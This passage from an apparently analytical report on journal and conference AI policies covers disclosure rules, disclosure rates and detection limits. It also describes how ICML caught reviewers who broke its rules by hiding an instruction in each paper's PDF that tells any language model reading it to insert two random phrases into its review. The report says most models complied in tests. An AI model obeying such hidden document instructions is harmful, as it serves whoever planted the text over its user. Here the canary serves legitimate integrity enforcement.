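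Signatories promise to put quality above volume, to keep human judgement at the centre of their use of AI, and to develop "responsible approaches" to it. None of the commitments in the announcement specifies what an author must declare or what a press must check. The founders invite signatories to show what steps they have taken, which could become a form of reporting. For now, the charter is more like a company's statement of principles than a journal's instructions to authors, which probably helps explain why it attracted so many signatures so quickly.

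PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, came last. On 2 December, Routledge (2026) described the publisher's recent policy changes for readers of its medical journal in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*. An earlier version of the policy, quoted in Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*, required authors to report any contribution by AI tools to a study or an article's contents. *PLOS Medicine AI Policy*, a guide by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, describes a narrower current rule, under which authors must declare when they use AI to generate or revise content, but not when they use it to correct spelling and grammar or rephrase for clarity.

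Within a few months, Springer Nature moved from exempting language polishing towards disclosing it, and PLOS moved the other way. Both publishers have large staffs who follow this subject closely, which suggests that the question is hard, rather than that some journals have been slow to think about it.

### Why authorship was easy

By contrast, the agreement about authorship has lasted. Blake cites a tracker of publishers' and societies' policies from October and November 2026, in which 46 of 50 ruled out AI authors.

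One reason is that editors could rely on existing authorship standards. The ICMJE already required every author to approve the final version and be accountable for the whole work, and COPE only had to point out that a chatbot can do neither. Authors also give up almost nothing by complying, since a researcher who removes ChatGPT from the byline keeps the help it gave and loses no credit. In the deterrence condition, the gain from breaking the rule (b) is therefore close to zero, and the chance of detection (p) is close to one because anyone can read a byline.

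Disclosure differs in each of these respects. Authors have a reason to avoid it, since 44% of the researchers in the Oxford survey worried that declaring AI use would make others think less of their work. Editors usually cannot tell whether a declaration is missing. Journals also had no settled rule to extend, because they already treated different kinds of help differently.

### What authors must declare, and where

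Much of the disagreement is about what a chatbot most resembles, because journals treat different kinds of help differently. Authors have never had to declare a spell-checker, but they describe laboratory instruments and statistical software in the methods. Journals have long let authors use the acknowledgements to thank a colleague or an editor for help with the text. Many editors would refuse a paper secretly written by someone other than its listed authors.

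Each of these comparisons has supporters. In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, a post on the publisher JMIR's blog, Leung (2026) tells authors to report AI tools in the methods as rigorously as any other research instrument. The ICMJE's 2024 revision treated AI writing help like help from a colleague. JCOM, a journal of science communication, exempts routine editing and even translation in its policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Shenyang journals list polishing alongside ghostwriting.

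The table compares six current rules for an author who uses AI only to improve the wording. They include those of two smaller medical journals, Acta Orthopaedica (*AI policy*) and BCMJ (*Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*), and those of Elsevier, the largest commercial publisher (*Generative AI policies for journals*).

| Journal or publisher | Must the author declare polishing? | Where? |
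|---|---|---|
| PLOS, according to Manusights | No | For other uses: methods, acknowledgements or figure legend |
| Elsevier | Only if the tool substantively changes sentence structure or organisation | A separate declaration |
| Acta Orthopaedica | Yes, with the exact program and how the author used it | Methods |
| BCMJ | Yes | Cover letter and acknowledgements |
| BJPS | Yes, and the journal strongly discourages it | Directly after the abstract |
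| *Wutaishan Research*, according to Zhong | The journal does not allow it | – |

Even a journal that wants to exempt only language polishing from disclosure has trouble defining it. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE), in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication*, says it may be difficult to distinguish an author who generates text with AI and then edits it from one who writes a draft and then has AI edit it. The resulting text may be similar in both cases. EASE strongly recommends that journals specify whether authors must declare AI language editing, but accepts either policy.

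A journal's rules also depend on what its field thinks writing is for. In a clinical trial report the prose mainly conveys data, so letting a chatbot smooth the English seems harmless if the numbers are right. The editors of BJPS regard philosophy as something done by persons, for persons, with the aim of understanding and not just producing true statements. The *Youth Journal* gave a similar reason for its ban, that an idea cannot be separated from the words that express it. Medical and humanities journals may therefore never agree about using AI to polish prose, and it isn't obvious that they should.

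Journals could more easily agree on where authors should declare AI use. No field needs the declaration to be in the cover letter rather than the acknowledgements, and differing requirements create work for authors who resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere. They also make declarations harder to find and count. Research Information mentions efforts to develop a global reporting standard.

Some rules also require more detail than many authors can provide. If authors used AI for more than translation, BJPS asks them to report the tools, the dates and the exact wording of their prompts, so that a reader could reconstruct what they did. Elsevier tells authors to keep logs and drafts in case an editor wants to see them. In the Oxford survey, only 36% of researchers said they recorded their use of AI.

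In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) criticizes journals for asking whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it shaped. Researchers now use AI to help decide what to study, yet under most current rules, a chatbot that suggested the research question could get the same one-line mention as one that tidied the introduction. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record, as they work, of the choices AI shaped.

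### Images and peer review

Most of these rules concern text. Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues (2026) audited the policies of eleven medical journals, COPE and the ICMJE in *From policing authors to stewarding science*, published in August in the *MIT Science Policy Review*. They chose some journals for their influence, some because they are open access, and six because they are based in Africa, Asia or Latin America. Nine of the eleven explicitly barred AI authors and required disclosure of AI use. The team found no AI policy at the other two, both Brazilian, which appeared to rely on the ICMJE's.

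The journals differed much more about peer review. Three barred reviewers from using AI, one restricted it, three allowed it (typically with conditions), and four did not address it. *The Lancet* prohibited AI-made figures, *JAMA* discouraged them, and seven others allowed them, typically with conditions.

The audit used a small sample that the team chose by judgement, so its proportions cannot be generalised to all journals. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that few journals specified consequences for misusing AI or not disclosing it, but in their own table six of the eleven name a consequence or a procedure. They also list the ICMJE as having no rule on AI in peer review, although it had told reviewers since 2024 to ask permission before using it. Still, their main finding, that policies are most detailed about writing and less detailed about other uses, fits the history, because the first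 rules were a response to chatbots being listed as authors.

Images may deserve more attention than they get. In April 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man who had inhaled smoke from a forest fire. The authors had used an AI tool to move the ruler in the picture, and the tool garbled the ruler's scale. Reviewers missed the error, but a reader pointed it out on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The journal retracted the item at the authors' request. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the authors had not known about the journal's image policy.

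Elsevier adopted detailed rules for AI use in figures. Authors may use AI for flow charts and other explanatory pictures if they disclose it in the caption. They may also use it for graphs produced directly from the data by a reproducible method. They may not use it to create or alter primary images such as X-rays or microscope photographs, and must use established image software even to adjust brightness. For graphical abstracts, which summarise a paper in a picture, Elsevier forbids general-purpose image generators but encourages dedicated scientific illustration tools.

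Elsevier lets reviewers use AI for help with language and background searches, but only through "private" tools that neither keep the text nor train on it, and reviewers must disclose such help in their reports. BJPS forbids referees and editors to share a manuscript with any AI system, explicitly including Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. This protects authors' confidentiality, but it also denies editors one of the few ways to check whether authors have told the truth about their AI use.

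### One manuscript, three journals

Suppose a researcher writes an article herself, in slightly awkward English, then asks a chatbot to make the prose smoother. The chatbot restructures about a third of the sentences and swaps two paragraphs, but adds no arguments, facts or references. She checks every change. Subject matter aside, she could send the article to an Elsevier journal, to BJPS or to *Wutaishan Research*.

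At the Elsevier journal, she must declare the polishing because the chatbot changed the structure of her sentences. She would not have to declare it if the chatbot had only corrected spelling and punctuation. She adds a short statement that names the tool, explains why she used it, and confirms that she reviewed the result and takes full responsibility. The statement appears in the published article. The policy lists improving the clarity of an author's own text among the appropriate uses of AI, so declaring it should do her little harm.

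At BJPS, an author who uses AI to polish a paper discloses this in a statement directly after the abstract, where editors and referees will read it before the paper itself. Authors should also attach an account of their AI use with the dates and exact prompts. The journal warns that the more AI has influenced the text, the more likely a desk rejection is. If an author hides the polishing and the editors find out after publication, they may retract the article.

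The article is ineligible at *Wutaishan Research*, however careful she was. If the editors discover the polishing, they will reject the paper and, in serious cases, restrict or refuse her later submissions.

The three rules give her quite different reasons to be honest. Hiding the polishing from the Elsevier journal would save her one paragraph of writing, so b is small and a modest risk of exposure should deter her. At BJPS, a declaration lowers her chances of publication, so b is larger, but retraction is a severe penalty and could deter her even if exposure is unlikely. *Wutaishan Research* gives her the least reason to be honest once she has polished the text. Her paper would be rejected if she admitted it, so the only added penalty for being caught is whatever the editors decide about her future papers.

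The ban is meant to stop her from using the chatbot at all, which would avoid the problem. How well it works depends on whether she thinks the editors would notice if she used it. The *Youth Journal*, which has a similar ban, conceded in its announcement that detection tools are imperfect and that it could not fully screen its submissions or even the articles it had already published.

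## Do authors follow the disclosure rules?

Most authors who use AI do not seem to declare it, but counts of those who do range from 0.1% of papers in leading journals to 64% of submissions to a machine-learning conference. The lowest count, which is also the best known, comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* by He and Bu (2025), two researchers at Peking University. The journal *PNAS* published the paper in February 2026.

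### Five thousand journals

In January 2025, He and Bu searched by hand for the AI policies of 5,114 journals in the top quarter of a citation ranking. One language model sorted the policies, a second checked the sorting, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They counted only rules about authors' use of AI in writing, not rules about images or peer review. About 70% of the journals had a policy. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. The researchers found no policy at the other 1,529 journals. One of the two permissive journals, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, explained that it does not ask authors to disclose AI use because its office cannot screen for it consistently.

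The team then estimated how much AI text there was in 5.2 million abstracts published between January 2021 and June 2025. They did this for groups of abstracts, not for individual ones. Language models use some adjectives much more often than people do, so a group that contains some AI text will have a mixture of the two patterns. If an adjective has frequency h in human text and a in AI text, its expected frequency in the group is

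(1 − α) × h + α × a,

where α is the share of AI text. The researchers looked for the value of α that best fitted all the adjectives together. Here is an invented example with one word. Suppose "intricate" makes up 1 in 10,000 adjectives in human text, 21 in 10,000 in AI text, and 5 in 10,000 in the group. Then α is (5 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 20%. The calculation cannot identify which abstracts contain the AI text.

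The estimated share rose steeply from 2023, fastest in the physical sciences and in countries where English is not the main language. It rose at similar rates in journals with and without a policy. Average monthly growth, measured in logarithms, was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.72). Three other ways of detecting AI text gave similar trends.

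Finally, He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers for disclosures that AI had helped with the writing. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) had one. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, but the sample contained only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the last figure represents about twenty papers at most.

### Did the policies fail?

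He and Bu conclude that the policies "have largely failed to promote transparency or restrain AI adoption". The evidence is much weaker for the claim about adoption than for the one about transparency.

The researchers found that 96.8% of journals allow AI for writing and editing, so most of the policies were not designed to restrain its use. An author who polishes a paper with ChatGPT and discloses it follows the rules but still adds to the estimated share of AI text. Only a ban should reduce that share, and 27 bans are too few for a useful comparison. The method also cannot distinguish polishing from ghostwriting, so it cannot show whether authors went beyond what their journals allowed.

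The comparison would be weak even if every journal had wanted less AI use. He and Bu did not know when each policy began, so a journal that wrote its policy in December 2024 counts as having one throughout, although nearly all its papers came out earlier. Nearly 800 more journals had adopted disclosure rules by October 2025, so some in the "no policy" group may have had rules when the study's last papers came out. Both errors make the two groups look more alike than they were. Editors already receiving many AI-written papers may also have adopted a policy sooner, which would hide any effect it had.

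The growth test also reduces five million abstracts to a few dozen monthly figures per group, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. Authors often write a paper before they know which journal will take it, so one journal's policy may have little influence on how they write.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023, which allows a before-and-after comparison, though for reviewers rather than authors. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale screened submissions and reviews at ten AACR journals. The number of reviews with detected AI text fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter of the ban, then started climbing again. They report a drop of more than 50% in their summary, but the drop from 46 to 34 is 26%. The ban may have delayed the rise by a few months, though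 with counts this small the dip could also be chance.

The claim about transparency has better support. About two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals had such a policy, so we would expect roughly the same result if the policies had no effect on disclosure. This check is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others, but it is more direct evidence than the growth in AI text.

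Still, 0.1% is probably too low. He and Bu say their count covered the methods and acknowledgements, although their search terms also included headings for AI declarations. Some journals ask for the declaration in the cover letter or the submission system, where readers of the paper would not see it. He and Bu could also search only papers they could download. Journals in which more than three-quarters of the articles are open access supplied two-thirds of their full-text sample, but only about a quarter of the papers in the whole collection.

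### The 40:1 ratio

For the first quarter of 2025, He and Bu divided the estimated share of AI content by the disclosure rate and got about 40. They interpreted this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) likewise reported that only one in 40 papers suspected of AI use includes a disclosure.

The ratio divides a share of text by a share of papers, so it does not support that reading. A ratio of 40 and a disclosure rate of 0.43% imply that AI wrote about 17% of the text. In a batch of 1,000 papers, AI could have written 170 entirely and none of the rest, or it could have written 17% of every paper. About four papers disclose in either case. Based on the ratio alone, the share of AI users who disclose could be one in 40 or about one in 230.

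The two numbers also come from different sets of papers. The AI estimate uses abstracts from all the journals, while the disclosure rate uses the skewed full-text sample. The few authors who disclosed AI use may not be among those whose prose looks AI-written, and some who didn't disclose may have used AI only in ways their journals exempt. Still, the ratio shows that AI text was far more common than disclosure of it. Calculating the ratio the same way every year could also show whether disclosure was catching up.

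### Newer counts

In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) largely avoided the tilt towards open access by randomly sampling 12,866 engineering articles, including many behind subscriptions. Only one article from 2023 declared AI help with the writing, but 1.1% did in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Replacing 0.43% with 3.7% would reduce the 40:1 ratio to less than 5:1. This comparison mixes fields and periods, but it shows how much the ratio depends on which papers researchers can download.

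Of the 98 articles with a declaration, 79 came from Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate AI statement in the manuscript. In 2025, 7.0% of the Elsevier articles included a declaration, compared with 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Authors seem much more likely to declare AI use when a publisher gives them a set place to do it.

Some medical publishers ask every author whether they used AI. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, examined 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 *JAMA* Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found a rate of 5.7% among 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals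 in 2024, after the group had made the question mandatory. Surveys at the time found that 50% to 76% of researchers used AI in their research. The true gap is smaller than it looks, because the surveys measured whether researchers ever use AI and each disclosure form covers only one paper. Even so, it is hard to believe that so many AI users produce nearly all their papers without it.

Readers may learn even less than editors do. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) found declarations of AI writing help in only 15 of the 7,251 articles they examined from that journal, or 0.2%. Their sample began in 2022, before the journal asked about AI use, and they did not count AI used for code or figures, but those differences probably do not explain the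 whole gap.

Disclosure is far more common in fields where AI use is ordinary. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. ICLR had encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP also let them answer on a checklist.

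In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) studied working papers, which economists circulate before journal publication. Almost none disclosed AI use in early 2023, but about one in five did between July and October 2026.

Mathematicians have also begun to disclose AI use. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports a Ghent University professor's check of all 152 new preprints in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September 2026. Of these, 85 (55.9%) had no statement about AI. In 6, the authors said they had not used it, and in 8 they reported using it only for language, typesetting or figures. In the other 53 (34.9%), they reported using it for the mathematics itself.

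De Bie then emailed every paper's authors, asking for a statement if the paper had none and commenting on it if there was one. He had received 33 replies when he wrote up the results. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision, and some refused on principle to name the model they had used. His count covers only two fields in one week, and a missing statement does not prove that anyone used AI. Even so, a third of the papers credited AI with part of the mathematics, a much bigger admission than using it to polish language, which medical authors seem reluctant to mention.

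| Source | Papers | Period | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Leading journals, mostly open access | 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Articles in *JAMA Network Open* | 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Submissions to *JAMA* Network journals | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles | 2025 | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submissions to BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
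| Fourie | Economics working papers | July to October 2026 | About 20% |
| De Bie | Mathematics preprints in two fields | One week, September 2026 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted at EMNLP | 2025 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Submissions to ICLR | 2026 | 64% |

The higher counts are mostly more recent, so some of the spread may be due to change over time. They also include AI used for code, data or proofs, which He and Bu, Wolfrath and colleagues, and Cokyasar left out.

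### The limits of detection

Measuring how many authors break a disclosure rule requires knowing who used AI. Estimates of AI text in published work are now fairly consistent about the trend, but less so about the level. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, chose eight words that chatbots use unusually often, such as "crucial" and "pivotal", and counted papers that used at least two of them. If the fastest growth seen before 2023 had continued, there would have been about 849,000 such papers in 2024. There were 1.58 million, a surplus equal to about 12% of all papers that year. Papers using "red", "blue" or "yellow" showed no comparable jump.

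At the AACR's journals, Evanko and Di Natale detected AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024 but 10% of the methods sections. Wolfrath and colleagues, using a different detector and threshold, flagged 11.3% of the articles in *JAMA Network Open* in March 2025. These figures measure different things, and none is the share of authors who use AI.

Authors can also change which words they use, so a fixed list of words becomes less reliable for detecting chatbot use over time. In early 2024 several widely read studies listed words that suggest a chatbot was used, and Gray notes that some of those words soon became less common. Cokyasar found a similar shift in engineering abstracts between the first and second halves of 2025, as use of "showcase" fell by 34% and use of "robust" rose by 32%.

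Researchers have compared detected AI use with declared use paper by paper, and the two overlap very little. Over the whole period, Wolfrath and colleagues flagged 195 articles, of which 6 (3.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. However, the detector missed 9 of the 15 articles that disclosed such help, either because their authors had used AI too lightly to reach its threshold of 10% AI text or because the software failed.

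Fourie found a similar result in economics, where about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use and about one in seven papers that disclosed it were flagged. Of the disclosures that specified what AI was used for, four in five mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, which leaves no trace in the prose. A detector run on the introduction cannot verify those uses or identify authors who used AI in the same ways without disclosing it.

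Detection software can also flag honest authors. Evanko and Di Natale tested theirs on 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and found 40 false positives, or 0.22%. In *JAMA Network Open*, the monthly share of articles flagged reached 2.2% before tools like ChatGPT became popular. Among 10,000 honest authors, the lower rate would produce 22 false accusations and the higher one 220. Either rate is low enough for estimating a trend, but an editor deciding whether to reject a paper would need other evidence even at the lower rate. Cokyasar also cites earlier research in which detectors often misjudged competent prose by authors writing in a second language.

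Even when a detector correctly flags AI use, the author may not have broken a rule. The AACR team could not distinguish text that AI had generated from text it had translated or edited, and many journals treat these differently. Old abstracts are also an easy test for a detector, because no one had used a chatbot to fix their grammar.

### Why authors stay silent

Some authors do not know that they should disclose their use of AI. Most researchers in the Oxford University Press survey were unsure what to disclose, although Research Information reports that 45% used AI to edit their write-ups. *JAMA*'s own researchers similarly suggested, in a published reply to a letter (*Author AI Disclosure*), that low reported rates may reflect different opinions about what authors should disclose.

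Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02, while editing a paper for readability came near the bottom. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. This suggests that authors mostly disclose a use that their peers consider among the least necessary to disclose, though it doesn't show that anyone hid synthetic data, since editing is far more common.

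Faulty memory is also an obstacle to disclosure. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote and came up with ideas, sometimes with AI. A week later, they often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own. A researcher who fills in a disclosure form months after drafting a paper may unintentionally leave out some uses of AI.

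Authors who do understand the rule have little reason to fear breaking it. Roy Perlis, who led the *JAMA* study, told MedPage Today (2026) that "we simply have to trust authors to be honest". In the earlier invented example of deterrence, an author caught with an undeclared use lost thirty working days. If the journal catches one case in a thousand, the expected penalty is 0.03 days, or about a quarter of an hour, which could be less time than it takes to write the declaration.

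Many researchers in the Oxford survey also feared that disclosing AI use would count against their work, and experiments give some support to that fear. He and Bu cite a paper on "the transparency dilemma" by Schilke and Reimann (2025), which reports that people lose trust in someone who discloses AI use. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe related work by Reif and others, in which people judged employees who had help from AI to be less competent and less motivated than those who had human help. If authors lose trust by disclosing and lose nothing by staying silent, a disclosure rule mostly penalises those who follow it.

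It is less clear how far this applies to scientific papers. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment with research summaries in which readers rated text written by people and edited by AI as the clearest. Readers speculated about where the text came from when they saw no disclosure, and trusted it more when they saw one. Perhaps readers object to AI writing a text but not to AI editing it. Editors at the AACR's journals rejected papers with detected AI text more often before peer review, but those papers may simply have been worse.

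In the BMJ Group's data, submissions that disclosed AI use had slightly fewer authors on average than those that didn't (8.39 against 8.90). This is weak evidence against fear of embarrassment as the main reason for not disclosing, since large teams might then disclose more readily because no single author would take the blame. However, large teams may also find it harder to keep track of who used what.

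Better forms could help authors who are confused about what to disclose or forget how they used AI. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form that walks authors through the possible uses of AI and then drafts the statement. In a trial with 31 authors, it produced longer and more complete statements without making the authors less comfortable about disclosing. But a form cannot make anyone answer truthfully. BMJ Group made its question mandatory, and 94% of submissions still declared no AI use.

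### Were the rules meant to reduce AI use?

Editors can reply that they intended disclosure rules only to make clear that humans are responsible for the paper, not to reduce AI use. He and Bu suggest in their discussion that this may be the true objective, although their title implies otherwise. If it is, the growth of AI text in journals with policies does not show that the rules failed, and the study's headline comparison has little bearing on whether they work.

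The low disclosure counts are harder to dismiss. COPE already holds authors responsible for their papers whether or not they disclose anything. On that basis, the *Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists* holds authors solely responsible for errors that come from AI and leaves disclosure optional. If responsibility were the only aim, journals would not need a disclosure rule.

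Perlis told MedPage Today that disclosing at least makes authors think about their responsibility for a moment. The conference statements give little reason to believe this. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 71% of researchers expected a disclosure to include a declaration of responsibility, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements included one. Authors who leave it out are not necessarily rejecting responsibility. Including it may not mean much either, since one statement that accepted "full responsibility" appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and an AI detector flagged that statement as AI-generated.

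More practically, disclosure helps reviewers decide what to check. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing 42 papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. At least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. One received good scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages but had not noticed that the later proofs were empty. Another had been written entirely by AI and never read by its authors, as they admitted when they replied to their reviews. Their responsibility for every line did not help the reviewers, who needed to know about the AI use before they started reading.

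## What happens when a scientific venue checks and punishes?

Authors who hide their use of AI from a journal rarely face consequences. But in 2026, several computer science conferences and a large preprint server looked for violations and punished the people they caught. The best documented case is the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main venues in its field. In March 2026 it rejected 497 papers because reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to.

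### ICML gives reviewers a choice

Authors who submit a paper to ICML must nominate one of themselves as its reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other people's papers. Before the 2026 conference, the organisers surveyed people who had reviewed the year before. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that opinion was split. In the survey that tested a complete ban on AI, about 40% of reviewers strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some use. About half said that, as authors, they would insist on reviewers who used no AI. The figures are rough because only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, but the organisers concluded from them that any single rule would alienate a large part of the field.

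ICML wrote two policies on reviewers' use of large language models. Policy A banned the models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search or a spelling checker. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper, find related work and polish their prose, but not to summarise or judge the paper.

Authors stated whether they required Policy A or would accept B, and reviewers stated which they preferred. A reviewer who was also an author of a Policy A paper had to be willing to follow Policy A. The organisers assigned A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either would do, so everyone under Policy A had agreed to it. They then told each reviewer which policy applied, and the rules warned that reviewers who broke their assigned policy could lose their own submissions.

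### Two phrases out of 170,000

To find violations, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, telling any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. A person reading the paper would not see the instruction. The organisers drew each paper's pair of phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the PDF to a model and used its output.

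A coincidence is possible but very unlikely. The dictionary yields 170,000 × 169,999 / 2 pairs, or about 14.4 billion, so the chance of drawing any given pair for a paper is below one in ten billion. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues give this figure in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*.

The chance of a false match is somewhat higher, because people use some of these phrases anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest review contains ten phrases from the dictionary. Those ten make 45 pairs, so the chance that the paper's own pair is among them is 45 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 320 million. If all of ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews had been like this one, the chance of even one false match would have been about one in 4,000. For the reviews that actually fell under Policy A, Agarwal and colleagues put the chance at one in 10,000.

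Drawing the phrases at random also protects honest reviewers who happen to write like a chatbot. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), whose method ICML adapted, points out that an ordinary AI-text detector can have a low average error rate and still repeatedly accuse the same person because of their writing style. A random pair of phrases doesn't depend on anyone's style, and it changes from paper to paper. The method brings the risk to honest reviewers (q in the deterrence condition) close to zero.

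A person then inspected every flagged review, partly to rule out cases where the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it. ICML did not use general AI-text detectors.

The check found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and this is a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues thought it might catch only the most careless violations, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Language models also did not always follow the instruction, though in tests shortly before the submission deadline, most did so in more than 80% of cases. If that were the only reason for misses, the true number would be at most about 1,000, but nobody knows how many the check missed for other reasons. ICML also took no action on this evidence against reviewers under Policy B, even though they had also promised not to let a model judge the paper.

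### Who lost a paper

The 795 reviews came from 506 reviewers. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. (The organisers first linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and corrected this on 26 March.) ICML deleted every flagged review. Fifty-one reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, and ICML removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted their other reviews too.

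The other 108 reviewers had broken the same promise, but no paper depended on them as its reciprocal reviewer, so they received a much lighter penalty. They may still face consequences later. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference collects the names of people who break its rules and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask.

Rejecting a paper also punishes the reviewer's co-authors. Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper with four colleagues, and one of them, the reciprocal reviewer, has a chatbot write a review. The student loses the paper's place at the conference, though she did nothing wrong and could hardly have prevented it. Reviewing is confidential, and ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer, so she would not have known which rule her colleague was under unless he told her.

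ICML had given notice in its ethics rules that reviewers who neglect their duties may lose every paper they have co-written, "regardless of the merit of the submission". Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, also warned of "cascading desk rejections" for authors who abuse the system in other ways, such as submitting low-quality AI-generated papers. A group leader who co-signs such a paper can lose all of his or her submissions, and so can the co-authors of those submissions, even if the leader knew nothing about the abuse. Notice makes a penalty less surprising, but it does not make the student responsible for her colleague's review.

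A better defence is that authors at ICML receive several reviews and supply a reviewer in return. If that reviewer hands the work to a chatbot, the authors have not done their share, even if only one of them knew. This is a reasonable argument for rejecting the paper whose authors nominated the offender, but a poor one for rejecting the offender's other papers. ICML's penalty seems about right, since it rejected only papers whose reciprocal reviewer had broken the rules, though it could have gone further under those rules.

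The conference also had few other penalties available. Its reviewers are unpaid, so it could not cut their pay, and dismissal would do little to punish someone who did not want to review. It could have barred the offenders from submitting the following year, which would have spared this year's co-authors. But that would have kept the 497 papers under consideration even though their nominated reviewers had broken the conference's rules.

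The organisers established only that each flagged reviewer had used a language model at some point in composing the review. They did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and some of the reviews may have been accurate and fair. Limiting the check in this way was probably right, because arguing over the merits of 795 reviews would have taken months and settled little. But it meant that the penalty bore no relation to the harm. A reviewer who read the paper closely and then pasted in one paragraph from a chatbot received the same penalty as one who never opened the paper.

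The rejections also caused trouble for others. Area chairs, the senior volunteers who each oversee reviews for a batch of papers, had to find replacements for the deleted reviews. The organisers expected some punished reviewers to stop answering messages about the papers they were still handling.

Researchers disagreed about whether punishing reviewers was worth it. In Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, one said the penalties would "only demotivate all the reviewers", who would in future avoid the option that bans AI. This would partly be a success, since the two policies were meant to get people who want to use AI to say so. It would be a problem only if too few reviewers were left for authors who want reviews done without AI. Those authors must be willing to review without AI themselves, which should limit any shortage.

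### ICLR enforces the easier of two rules

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had a harder time. Its policy required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for whatever the model produced. Authors disclosed AI use in 64% of submissions in 2026. In November 2025, a company that makes AI-text detectors examined the reviews, which ICLR publishes. The company estimated that AI had written 21% of them entirely, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

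On 19 November, ICLR (2025) responded that it would desk reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it, and would keep rejecting papers with false claims or invented references. It would use detectors only to decide which papers deserved a closer look. Because detectors make mistakes, area chairs had to find concrete evidence of such faults before ICLR punished anyone. The organisers promised to report on the rejected papers "in a transparent manner".

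ICLR later reported that it had desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, or 4%, for procedural and content violations of every kind. It did not report separate counts for AI cases or for undisclosed AI use, but it said that invented references partly explained why the rate was higher than in earlier years.

ICLR's enforcement against authors relied largely on those references. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each suspect paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let the authors appeal.

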